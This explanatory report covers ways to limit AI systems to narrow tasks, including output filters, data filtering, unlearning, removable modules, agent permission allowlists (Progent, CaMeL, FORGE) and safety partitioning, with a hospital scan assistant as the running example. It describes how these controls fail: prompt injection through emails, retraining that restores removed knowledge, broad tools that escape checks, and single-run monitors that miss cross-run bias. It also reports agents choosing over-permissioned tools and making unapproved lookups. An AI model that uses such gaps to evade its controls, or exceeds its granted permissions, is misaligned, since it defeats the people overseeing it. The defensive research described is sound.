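In a medical test, Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as the main model and trained a model about a fortieth of its size on questions and answers about biomedical research. With the filter set to reject 10% of valid answers, the ceiling was below 10^-10 for 95% of the out-of-scope answers in the test set.

Getting every answer in the test set under a ceiling is harder, probably because the set contains short answers and the small model can't give a very short answer a tiny probability. A ceiling of 10^-5 for the whole set meant refusing 15% of valid answers. On a benchmark of medical questions, the main model scored 73.4% without the filter. Counting only correct answers that passed the filter, it scored 66.7% with a ceiling of 10^-5 and 47.7% with 10^-10. The vendor would also have to train the small model, run it on every answer and pay for repeated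 tries.

The filter checks only the answer, which protects it from malicious prompts but also makes it miss some out-of-scope answers. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant that answers "Once a year" when asked how often to shower. The answer passes because it is a normal answer about tax returns. They suggest training the main model to repeat the subject in its answers, so that the filter could detect the word "shower". The small model may also fail to distinguish a sentence from its opposite, so the certificate doesn't protect against incorrect advice about the assigned subject.

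Certification would work less well for the hospital's assistant, because its most dangerous out-of-scope answers are about brain scans. The detector's documentation covers scans and bleeds at length, so a small model trained on it might assign a high probability to "this scan shows a bleed". The ceiling for that sentence would then be high, and the filter could release it. Certification would be much better at blocking answers on unrelated subjects, such as holiday plans.

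The experiments by Yunis and colleagues are more encouraging for limits this fine. They tried to make a model summarise news but refuse to summarise anything else. Most of the trained methods succeeded when the training examples included other kinds of summary for the model to refuse. The vendor could similarly collect several hundred questions that ask for a diagnosis, along with the valid questions about alerts that most resemble them, and train the assistant to refuse the former and answer the latter.

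## Models built to be incapable of other tasks

A hospital assistant trained to refuse diagnoses can usually still make them. The training changes when the model answers but leaves most of what it has learned in place, so rewording the request or training the model a little more can bring the diagnoses back. A model that had never learned medicine could not give a competent diagnosis however someone worded the question.

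A model that never learned a subject may be hard to tell apart in ordinary use from one that learned it and was later trained not to show it. Researchers distinguish them by training both on text about the subject and measuring how much training each needs to gain or recover the ability. If a few dozen steps are enough, the model probably had the ability all along. Incapability is therefore a matter of degree, measured by the data and computing power someone would need to undo it.

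### Training a small model on one task

The most direct way to build a model that can't do other tasks is to train it from scratch on a single task. For example, a bleed detector trained only on labelled CT scans would not learn to write text.

This doesn't work for every task. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) gave small networks an artificial puzzle about strings of ones and zeros. In each of four simple tasks, the network has to determine whether a particular group of four bits contains an odd number of ones. In a composite task, it has to do the same for all 16 of those bits together. The string has 64 bits that might matter, and the network has to learn from examples which ones do.

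Of 40 networks trained on a mixture of all five tasks, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, compared with none of the 40 trained on the composite task alone.

The reason is that a network still does no better than guessing after finding 15 of the 16 relevant bits. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that also practises the simple tasks can find each group of four separately and then combine the results.

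Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad range of text. But a milder version of the effect could occur in medicine. If a detector recognised bleeds better when it was also trained on tumours and fractures, its developer would have to choose between a narrower model and a more accurate one.

### Distillation and pruning

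A developer with a large general model can try to extract one skill from it through *distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the large model's output probabilities on examples of the desired task. The student starts untrained and sees only those examples, so it has little chance to learn anything else.

*Pruning* instead deletes the parts of the large model that the task doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues scored each neuron by how much the model's average error on the task changed when they removed it:

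score = |average error with the neuron − average error without it|

They deleted the neurons with the lowest scores and then trained the model briefly to repair the damage.

Because skills often share neurons, pruning may not remove an unwanted skill cleanly. In one experiment, researchers trained networks on two composite puzzles and pruned them to keep only one. Even after they pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little extra training often restored some of the unwanted skill too. The amount restored varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting values.

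A fix worked on the puzzles. Before pruning, the researchers trained the network further on the wanted task and added a penalty to its error:

penalty = λ × the sum, over all neurons, of √(the sum of the neuron's squared weights)

λ sets the strength of the penalty, which pushes all of a neuron's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) towards zero unless the neuron is useful for the task. After this treatment, the researchers could no longer recover the unwanted skill.

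On more realistic tasks, pruning worked better than distillation. Pruned networks could recognise handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy at smaller sizes and with fewer examples than distilled ones. On predicting Python code, a pruned version of Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, reached a given error with much less new data than a distilled model of the same size. Part of this advantage comes from the training the model had already received before it was pruned.

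These results concern efficiency more than safety, because Michaud and colleagues did not test whether the digit and Python models had lost their other skills. The models may have kept them. After repair training, deleting random parts of the Llama model worked about as well as deleting the lowest-scoring parts, which suggests the method had not found a separate set of "Python neurons". Other skills may be easier to isolate. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some skills depend on a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information between words, and that disabling those heads impairs the skill.

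### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Filtering removes one subject from a model's training data but keeps the model general. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models that knew little about biology relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, then measured this knowledge with a public benchmark of related but harmless questions.

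The full filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, and more than 90% contained too few to need a closer look. A classifier then read the others and rejected those that seemed to be about the forbidden subject. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase.

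The filtered models performed at chance on the version of the benchmark that doesn't list answers for the model to compare. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss in performance on tests of other subjects, common sense, and reading.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on papers about the subject. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. The attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the need for computing power would not stop a serious attacker. The researchers expect good training data to be harder to get. The benchmark and its datasets cost more than $200,000 to make.

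Ordinary further training is the more likely problem for a hospital. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on Wikipedia text, circuit breakers, which scramble a model's activations on forbidden subjects, quickly stopped working. Models whose original training data had been filtered to exclude those subjects still knew no more about them than before. A hospital that adapted a model to its own paperwork could therefore disable some safeguards by accident, but it probably wouldn't undo the effects of data filtering.

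In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove models' medical knowledge while keeping their knowledge of biology. They filtered individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, because a useful page on another subject may contain one medical sentence. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology and equally well on other subjects.

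Token filtering also made refusal easier to teach. After the same refusal training, a filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. However, the filtered models were worse at distinguishing one medical field from another. This would be a problem for the assistant that explains bleed alerts. It has to discuss bleeds without diagnosing them, so removing all medical knowledge would leave it unable to do part of its job.

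Some developers already release biology models trained on filtered data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Evo 2 and ESM3-open as examples. Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's leaves out many viral proteins.

### Unlearning and removable modules

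Filtering has to happen before training, which is expensive to repeat. *Unlearning* tries to remove a subject from a finished model, but the knowledge tends to come back. Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical ability in the 1.8-billion-parameter model after token filtering as after a leading unlearning method. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods on knowledge related to biological and chemical weapons, and none prevented relearning. Peleg, Singh and colleagues note in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) that knowledge can also reappear without further training when someone paraphrases a question or asks it indirectly, and that existing benchmarks miss this.

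The most promising result of 2026 avoids both problems by preparing during training for the later removal of knowledge about restricted subjects. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds a small module for each restricted subject to every layer of a model. When a batch of training text is about virology, for example, the software switches on the virology module and always updates it, but updates the shared part of the model only some of the time. Much of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in that module. The developer can later switch the module off for most customers and leave it on for a vaccine laboratory.

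Roland and colleagues tried this on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run produced about the same results as five separate runs on filtered data. The method's results were also close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

They measured removal by comparing each model with a baseline trained on all the data:

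compute ratio = training the baseline needed to reach the same error ÷ the baseline's total training

A ratio of 1 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as the baseline does, and 0 would mean complete removal. When half the training data had no subject labels, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. Once a module has begun to specialise, it seems to also absorb unlabelled text on its subject.

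A ratio of 0.60 is still far from incapability. Roland and colleagues suspect that much of what remains in small models is general command of the language, and the ratio did fall as the models grew. But their attempts to restore removed subjects used only about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. They also did not test models as large as those leading companies sell, or whether the separation persists after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied a related technique to models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, though this version adds modules to a model that has already learned its general abilities.

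Switching off a module restricts only people who can't switch it back on. This is enough when a company runs the model on its own servers, but if the company gave customers the model file, it would have to delete the module first.

### Keeping only what the task needs

Filtering, unlearning and removable modules all start from a list of subjects to remove. In *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), Casper argues that a model in a high-stakes setting should have the knowledge its application requires "and nothing more". He calls this *passive scoping*, a form of allowlisting, and contrasts it with *active scoping*, which removes specific dangers. He sees value in both, but active scoping covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of. Passive scoping would also make a model safer against hidden faults and unforeseen kinds of misuse.

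Limiting a system to one purpose calls for an allowlist, because a list of dangers would not include harmless requests outside that purpose. However, the best experiments test the removal of listed subjects. The evidence for passive scoping, which removes whatever is not on the allowlist, is weaker, partly because Michaud and colleagues did not test what their realistic models could still do outside the task.

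The main objection is that safety-critical work often needs broad knowledge. Casper acknowledges that a model trained on highly curated data might not be capable enough for many applications. For example, a cyber defence model with no knowledge of attacks could not confirm that an intruder could exploit a flaw. Even a bleed detector has to learn what calcium deposits look like, since they appear bright on a CT scan, like bleeds. It is therefore hard to specify in advance what a task needs, and a developer may have to find out by removing training data and measuring what gets worse.

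The objection is weaker when a task has fixed inputs and outputs and the developer can collect examples of nearly everything it involves, as in sorting scans. For open-ended work, such as responding to a cyberattack, it is more realistic to remove a few listed subjects or restrict access.

A model can also regain missing knowledge from documents it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models did well when they received the relevant abstract with the question. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, but no model withstood the combination of further training and supplied documents. An assistant trained without medicine could regain some medical knowledge from a search tool connected to a hospital's clinical guidelines. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could use this weakness deliberately by keeping sensitive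 knowledge in a database that only trusted users' models can search.

Anyone with the model file and enough data can defeat any of these methods by training the model further. For a single-purpose product, that person is perhaps more likely to be one of the vendor's own engineers adding a feature than an attacker. Incapability still helps, because retraining a model takes more effort than editing a system prompt and is harder to hide.

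### A dedicated detector or a general model for brain scans

A dedicated bleed detector accepts only scans, so no one can give it a new ability by pasting in a clinical guideline. Adding report writing would mean building a substantially new model.

A specialised model doesn't have to be less accurate than a general-purpose one. Rathi and Radford built a classifier that finds medical words in text, using two small models with 122 million parameters in total. It scored 0.88 on a measure that combines missed words and false alarms, against 0.81 for a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters. But the small models had trained on educational web pages covering many subjects, and replacing half of that text with medical papers made almost no difference. The result is stronger evidence for building small models for a task than for narrowing their training data, and it may not apply to images.

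The hospital would give up some useful abilities. The detector could not use a note that the patient had recently had brain surgery, or flag a tumour it was never trained to find. Adding each new finding would require more labelled scans and another round of tests. A narrow task also does not guarantee reliable results for every group of patients, as the Melbourne detector's poor performance in outpatients suggests.

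These losses matter little when the model sorts the queue, because a radiologist still reads every scan and can consider the patient's history and notice the tumour. They would matter much more if the model drafted reports, since a useful draft has to cover whatever the scan shows.

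## Lists of permitted tasks and tools for AI agents

An *agent* is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools, such as a browser, a database or a command line. It can do harm even if everything it writes is on topic. Suppose the vendor of the bleed detector connects its assistant to the hospital's scan queue so it can view scans, move urgent ones forward and alert a radiologist. The hospital then has to limit the assistant's actions as well as its answers. The simplest way is an *allowlist*, a list of permitted actions with everything else denied.

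A model can only propose an action, usually by writing the name of a tool and some input values. Other software carries it out, so the hospital can put a check between the model and that software that does not depend on the model's behaviour. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that software should authorise each action at this point instead of giving the agent broad permissions at the start.

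### Default denial and least privilege

The main ideas date from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles. Universities still teach them, and Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reprints them for a course on computer security. Three of the eight matter most for agents.

*Least privilege* means that every program runs with only the permissions its job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. *Complete mediation* means that software checks every access, and doesn't rely on an old check if permissions may have changed since. *Default denial*, which Saltzer and Schroeder called "fail-safe defaults", means that a program has no access unless a rule grants it. They argued that if an administrator forgets to permit something, a user soon runs into the refusal and complains, whereas forgetting to forbid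 something may go unnoticed because the program keeps working.

Agents often have far more access than this. According to *PRISM* (2026), mainstream agent software grants access to every connected tool once, at the start of a session. Agents also don't reliably choose the safer tool themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents picked a tool with excessive permissions more than 30% of the time, although a more limited one would have sufficed.

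Organisations usually give human staff permissions by role, because nobody could reissue them for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out which permissions the task needs when it assigns the work. The software can then give the agent only the logins it needs, which prevents it from misusing any others, however capable it is.

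### A policy for the brain-scan assistant

A list of tool names is too coarse. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a payment tool: once the tool is on the list, the model can enter any recipient. A useful rule therefore covers the tool, the values the agent may enter (its *arguments*), the records it may touch and the time at which it may act. A policy for the hospital's assistant could have three rules:

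| Tool | Permitted values | Applies to | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read scan | A scan number | Head CT scans in the emergency queue, patients aged 22 and over | Until a radiologist opens the scan |
| Set priority | "Urgent" only | Scans the assistant has read in this session | Until a radiologist opens the scan |
| Notify | A scan number | The radiologist on duty | Once per scan, within ten minutes of marking it urgent |

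The software rejects and logs every other request. It also sets the recipient and a fixed message for each notification, so the assistant can't write to anyone else or add a diagnosis. The assistant can't directly move a scan back in the queue, because the priority tool accepts only one value.

Suppose the assistant has read scan 4127 and proposes to move it forward:

1. The assistant writes a request to set the priority of scan 4127 to "urgent". Nothing in the queue changes yet.
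2. The checking software intercepts the request and confirms which agent sent it and that the session is still valid.
3. It looks for the tool on the list.
4. It checks that 4127 is a scan number and that "urgent" is a permitted priority.
5. It looks up the scan and confirms that it is still in the emergency queue, that the patient is old enough, that the assistant has read it and that no radiologist has opened it.
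6. If every check succeeds, the software changes the priority with its own login, which the assistant never holds, and records the action. If any check fails, it leaves the queue alone and returns the reason, so that the assistant can try something else.

Steps 2 to 6 don't use a language model, so the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer. Step 5 has to use the current state of the queue, because the software might reorder a scan that a radiologist already has open if its information is five minutes old.

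*AgentCap* (2026) describes a policy engine that also checks where each value came from. The policy's author marks the user's instruction as trusted and free text from documents as untrusted. The engine can then approve a payment to a recipient the user named and refuse one to a recipient who appears only in a document. If the engine approves a request, it issues a digital token, which a separate gateway verifies before passing the request to the tool.

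### What the policy settles

The three rules give clear answers to some requests but are no help with others:

| Action | Result under the policy |
|---|---|
| Read a routine screening scan | Refused, because the scan is in another queue |
| Send a scan to a specialist at another hospital | Refused, because no tool on the list does this |
| Alert a radiologist who is off duty | Impossible, because the software chooses the recipient |
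| Mark a scan without a bleed as urgent | Allowed |
| Mark every scan in the queue as urgent | Allowed, one scan at a time |
| Ignore a scan with an obvious bleed | Never checked, because the assistant makes no request |

The policy limits the assistant to its job but doesn't ensure that it does the job well. An allowlist is particularly weak against omissions, since the software checks only the actions that the agent proposes. The hospital still needs accuracy tests, and a radiologist still has to read every scan.

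A cap could stop the assistant from marking the whole queue urgent, which would defeat the purpose of setting priorities. But a serious road accident might bring in ten patients with head injuries within an hour, and a strict cap would block alerts when they were needed. The software would be safer if it called a person when the assistant reached the cap.

### Progent

The hospital can write three rules by hand because the assistant's job never changes. An office agent that books flights and pays invoices needs a different list for each task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the list. The model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then produces rules for which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. Ordinary software blocks any call that matches none of the rules.

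The difficulty is that an agent may learn what it needs only as it works. If a user asks it to do the jobs listed in an email, nobody knows which tools it needs until it has read the email. That email might also contain planted instructions, a form of attack known as *prompt injection*, and these could mislead the model that updates the rules. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. An update takes effect automatically only if

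A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows. Any update that would allow a new call needs approval. Permissions can therefore shrink automatically but can't grow without approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with instructions planted in the data. The agent and the model that wrote the rules were both the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. The researchers report that the agent completed ordinary tasks about as well as it did without Progent.

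The guarantee about new permissions contributed nothing to these figures. To simulate a careless user, the researchers approved every expansion automatically, so the solver's comparison never blocked anything. The initial list alone cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. The results mainly show that GPT-4o can write a reasonable list from a trusted request. With a person reviewing the initial list and each expansion, no attacks succeeded, but that test assumed a security-minded reviewer who would never permit payments to arbitrary recipients. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so such reviews might not take long.

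The AgentDojo policy also let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools for any task, so the test is weak evidence about limits on what an agent can read. Those limits matter a great deal in a hospital. Newer models have less need for Progent. Claude Sonnet 4 followed planted instructions in 6.8% of cases without it and 0.5% with it.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for covering only tool calls, which leaves attacks on the agent's written answers unaddressed. It also criticises Progent for relying on policies that are easy to get wrong. This second problem applies to the whole approach, because systems of this kind offer strong guarantees only if the policy is correct (*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, 2026).

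### CaMeL and FORGE

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the agent's work between two models and an interpreter. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the design. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other model, which has no tools, extracts information such as an address from emails and documents. The interpreter runs the plan, labels the extracted values and checks those labels against a policy before each tool call. An instruction planted in an email or document can change a value but can't add a step to the plan, and the policy can catch some of the changed values.

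*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure on AgentDojo than a filter on tool names, with a comparatively small drop in completed tasks. Shi and colleagues object that developers have to rebuild their agents to use it. A plan written in advance also seems poorly suited to work whose steps become clear only along the way, though it would suit scan triage, where the steps are always the same.

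*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that enforces policies on existing agents. People write the policy in Datalog, a language of logical rules, before the agent starts. A language model can translate the rules from plain English, but someone must check the translation. FORGE records every message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events that may have influenced each one. A policy can use this record to block emails that go to an outside recipient and were influenced by both untrusted content and sensitive data, while allowing emails that meet only one or two of these conditions.

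FORGE blocks every action that the policy denies, provided that it intercepts every relevant action and records events correctly. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo with a GPT-4o agent, using 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs, each repeated five times. They compared two policies. The *label policy* blocks consequential actions once the agent has read anything untrusted. The *source policy* checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from. All the defences in the table also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

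| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 56.9% | 25.2% |
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Allowlist of tool names | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, label policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| FORGE, source policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

The last column doesn't count attacks in which FORGE blocked every harmful call. These figures aren't directly comparable with Progent's, because the rate for unprotected agents was 25.2% here and 39.9% in the Progent study.

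The plain allowlist did well for such a simple measure. The source policy stopped 29 more attacks than the plain allowlist in every 1,000 attacked runs, but under it the agent failed 109 more of every 1,000 ordinary tasks. If attackers targeted one run in 100, a successful attack would have to do about 370 times as much harm as a failed task to justify the stricter policy. A leak of patient records might do that much harm, but a misdirected meeting invitation would not.

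Enforcing strict rules can also help an agent finish its work. Palumbo and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, models from late 2025 and early 2026, on simulated customer service tasks with detailed rules about refunds and bookings. FORGE blocked forbidden actions and gave the reason, so the agent could correct its mistake. With FORGE, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. GPT-5.2 improved by 14.5 percentage points on the airline tasks, while Gemini got slightly worse.

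### Broad tools and old exceptions

A single broad tool can remove most of the limits that a narrow list sets. Suppose an engineer gives the scan assistant a command line so that it can restart the queue when it freezes. The assistant can now read or change anything its server account can reach, so the three rules barely restrict it. The checking software can confirm that the command line is a permitted tool, but the text entered there could be almost any command.

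Actions can also bypass the check. FORGE doesn't cover code that opens its own network connection outside the channels FORGE monitors. The version of Progent that requires no changes to an agent can't check tools built into that agent.

The usual remedy for a broad tool is to use *typed arguments*, which restrict each value to a form that software can check. The engineer could replace the command line with a "restart queue" tool that takes no arguments. This works well when an agent needs a few known operations, but it would be impractical for a programming agent, which has to run code that nobody has written yet. In that case it may be better to control the step at which the work leaves the agent's computer. In one of FORGE's case studies, a coding agent could edit freely but couldn't upload its changes until security scans had covered every recent edit.

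Permissions also accumulate. A hospital might let the assistant read the outpatient queue during a staff shortage and then forget to withdraw the permission. If it grants two such exceptions a month and never withdraws them, the assistant has 48 after two years. If each exception expires after 30 days, about two are active at any time. In general,

active exceptions = exceptions granted per month × average lifetime in months

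once the system has run for longer than that lifetime. The user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people still grant agents more permissions than they need, as they have long done with other software.

Palumbo and colleagues tested very short-lived approvals in a system whose agents look up drug labels in an FDA database, requiring each new agent session to get fresh approval from a supervising agent. Without FORGE, GPT-4.1 agents made 40 unapproved lookups in 15 trials. With it, they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. The average run took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4, partly because agents had to ask for approval and try again.

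Expiry can also cause harm if a permission lapses overnight and the assistant stops raising alerts. The hospital should therefore put expiry dates only on the exceptions, and it can review the three core permissions on a schedule.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Old exceptions also give an agent more ways to combine its tools. Three tools form six ordered pairs of different tools and six ordered triples. If nine exceptions bring the total to 12 tools, they form 132 pairs and 1,320 triples. A reviewer who approves each tool separately doesn't examine these combinations. A tool that reads patient records and a tool that sends messages outside the hospital might each be reasonable, but together they allow the agent to leak patient records.

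Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, observed this problem in a live agent built on an open-weight model. In 22 of 60 runs, a series of individually permitted steps exceeded what the user had consented to. A guard that checked only whether each step fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that considered the steps in combination eliminated the failures. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every kind of failure because the model itself behaved well, without a guard having to intervene.

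Permissions can also combine across several agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for dangerous combinations before deployment, and *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) merges the policies of separate tools into one set of controls for the whole chain. Rules on data flow, like FORGE's rule for outgoing emails, are another remedy, but they depend on someone labelling the sensitive data and untrusted sources correctly.

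Some violations don't appear in any single run, however closely the software watches it. Suppose the scan assistant can read the name of a patient's insurer, which must not affect the patient's place in the queue. Every "urgent" request looks legitimate, but the assistant might be favouring patients with a particular insurer. Pandey and colleagues express rules of this kind as a condition on two runs, t and t′:

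if task(t) = task(t′) and permitted(t) = permitted(t′), then output(t) = output(t′)

Here, "permitted" information is information that is allowed to affect the outcome, such as the scan. Two runs with the same task and scan should produce the same priority, even if the insurers differ.

Pandey and colleagues prove that no monitor that checks one run at a time can enforce this rule without false alarms. The rule compares the outputs of two runs, and any run has the same output as itself, so a single run can never break it. A monitor that never flags an innocent run must therefore approve every run it checks, and so miss every violation. This is true even if the monitor is built on a more capable model. In their experiment, nine language models approved almost every step of a violation when they judged the steps separately, but flagged the violation when they saw the two runs side by side.

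The hospital could submit copies of the same scan under different insurers and compare the priorities. Because a model's output can vary by chance, the hospital would have to repeat the test many times and would get only statistical evidence. A simpler solution is to remove the insurer's name from what the assistant receives, which applies least privilege to data as well as to tools. That isn't possible when an agent needs the same information for another part of its job.

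### Approval for rare actions

Some actions are worth allowing but too risky to permit automatically. For such cases, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended requiring two keys, held by different people, so that a single mistake or deception isn't enough to authorize the action. For example, the scan assistant could propose sending an urgent scan to a specialist at another hospital, and a radiologist would confirm the recipient.

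This works only if the requests are rare and the reviewer has time to read them. A radiologist who had to approve every change of priority would save little work over sorting the queue alone, and would probably start approving requests without looking. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* presents a model that predicts which permissions a user would grant. When its confidence was high, the model was right 94.4% of the time, so it was still wrong about once in 18 decisions. It learns from users' past choices, so it may reproduce their habit of granting too much.

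## Keeping secondary functions subordinate to the safety function

Two permitted tasks can still interfere with each other. Suppose the hospital reviews and approves software that drafts reports automatically, then installs it on the same server as the bleed detector. On a busy night, a backlog of drafts could delay the analysis of a scan that shows a bleed. To prevent this, engineers make drafting *subordinate* to detection.

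The hospital can test for subordination by checking three properties:

- **The auxiliary function can't delay the primary one.** The hospital floods the server with drafting requests, sends in a scan and times the flag.
- **It can't alter the primary function's inputs or outputs.** The hospital runs the same scans with drafting on and then off, and compares the flags.
- **It stops first when resources run short.** The hospital takes away half the server's memory and checks that drafting stops while detection continues.

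Passing such tests is encouraging, but short tests may miss the worst combination of events. Engineers in older safety-critical industries therefore prefer designs that rule out most interference from the start.

### Separation in process plants, cars and aircraft

In a chemical plant, the ordinary control system keeps temperature and pressure at the values that suit production. A *safety instrumented system*, usually with its own sensors, logic and valves, shuts the process down if the pressure gets too high. IEC 61511, the international standard for these safety systems, lets a plant put other functions on the same equipment, but any hardware or software that could harm a safety function, in normal use or after a fault, has to meet the safety system's own requirements. Under that rule, if a crash in the drafting software could stop the bleed detector, the vendor would have to build and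 test the drafting software as rigorously as the detector, which would probably cost more than running it on a second server.

A car has less room for separate computers, so ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of car electronics, requires *freedom from interference*, meaning that a failure in one component can't spread to another and break a safety requirement. Its guidance covers timing, memory and the exchange of information. For example, a music app might take up too much processor time, overwrite the braking software's memory or delay its messages. A developer who can't show that these failures are impossible or contained has to develop the music app to the same standard as the braking software.

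Aircraft computers use *partitioning*. Under ARINC 653, a standard for avionics operating systems, each program gets its own memory and a fixed window in a repeating schedule. A maintenance program stuck in a loop uses up only its own window. The drawback is that if the safety function finishes early, the rest of its window may go unused.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Putting Limits On What AI Systems Can Do* describes splitting work among several AI processors or systems as one of the most common ways to keep AI within limits, with extra copies for safety-critical functions. But two processors may depend on the same power supply, network and scan archive, so the hospital would also have to check for shared dependencies.

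### A simple controller behind a complex one

Separation doesn't help when the complex software is doing the primary job and nobody can verify it. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed an architecture called Simplex for this situation. It pairs the complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify, and switches to the simple one before the system reaches a state from which the simple one couldn't bring it to safety. Aviation engineers call the general approach *run-time assurance*.

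Suppose a neural network steers a hospital delivery robot, and the simple controller does nothing except brake. The switch needs to know how much room the brakes require:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4 metres to stop. The switch must therefore brake when an obstacle is 2.4 metres away, whatever the network proposes. At 3 metres per second the stopping distance grows to 5.1 metres, and the robot might brake constantly in a crowded corridor.

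Engineers can establish this without proving anything about the network, but they have to trust the distance sensor. If the network and the switch share one sensor, a single fault can defeat both. Raik Brinkmann, then chief executive of the chip-verification company OneSpin Solutions, told Semiconductor Engineering that a second system acting as a safety mechanism was the best way to control AI, though he thought it could only reduce the risks.

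Simplex also needs a safe action and a way to recognise danger in time. For the bleed detector, leaving scans in their order of arrival is a tolerable fallback. Designing the switch that triggers it is harder, because no simple program can tell whether the detector has missed a bleed. A program that could would make the detector unnecessary. The switch could only catch cruder failures, such as a detector that returns no result for five minutes or flags every scan.

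### Working out the worst-case delay

Priority rules alone don't guarantee that a safety function will finish on time. For example, a car's processor might need 20 ms to check a camera image for pedestrians and have to finish within 50 ms of receiving it. The processor also runs a secondary job, a map update that takes 60 ms. The pedestrian check has priority, but the processor can't interrupt a job that has already started, so the check will miss its deadline if a map update starts just before the image arrives.

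In the worst case, the map job starts an instant before the image arrives. The check waits 60 ms, runs for 20 ms and finishes after 80 ms, which is 30 ms late. If the developer splits the map job into pieces of 25, 25 and 10 ms, the check waits for one piece at most:

worst-case time = longest auxiliary piece + time for the primary task

| Map job | Longest wait | Pedestrian check | Worst case | Within 50 ms? |
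|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 60 ms job | 60 ms | 20 ms | 80 ms | No |
| Pieces of up to 25 ms | 25 ms | 20 ms | 45 ms | Yes |

If a pedestrian check takes 20 ms and must finish within 50 ms of an image arriving, no piece of the map job may exceed 50 − 20 = 30 ms. Splitting the map job this way can slow it down. If a new image arrives every 50 ms, the processor alternates between map pieces and pedestrian checks, and a map update that used to take 60 ms can take 100 ms.

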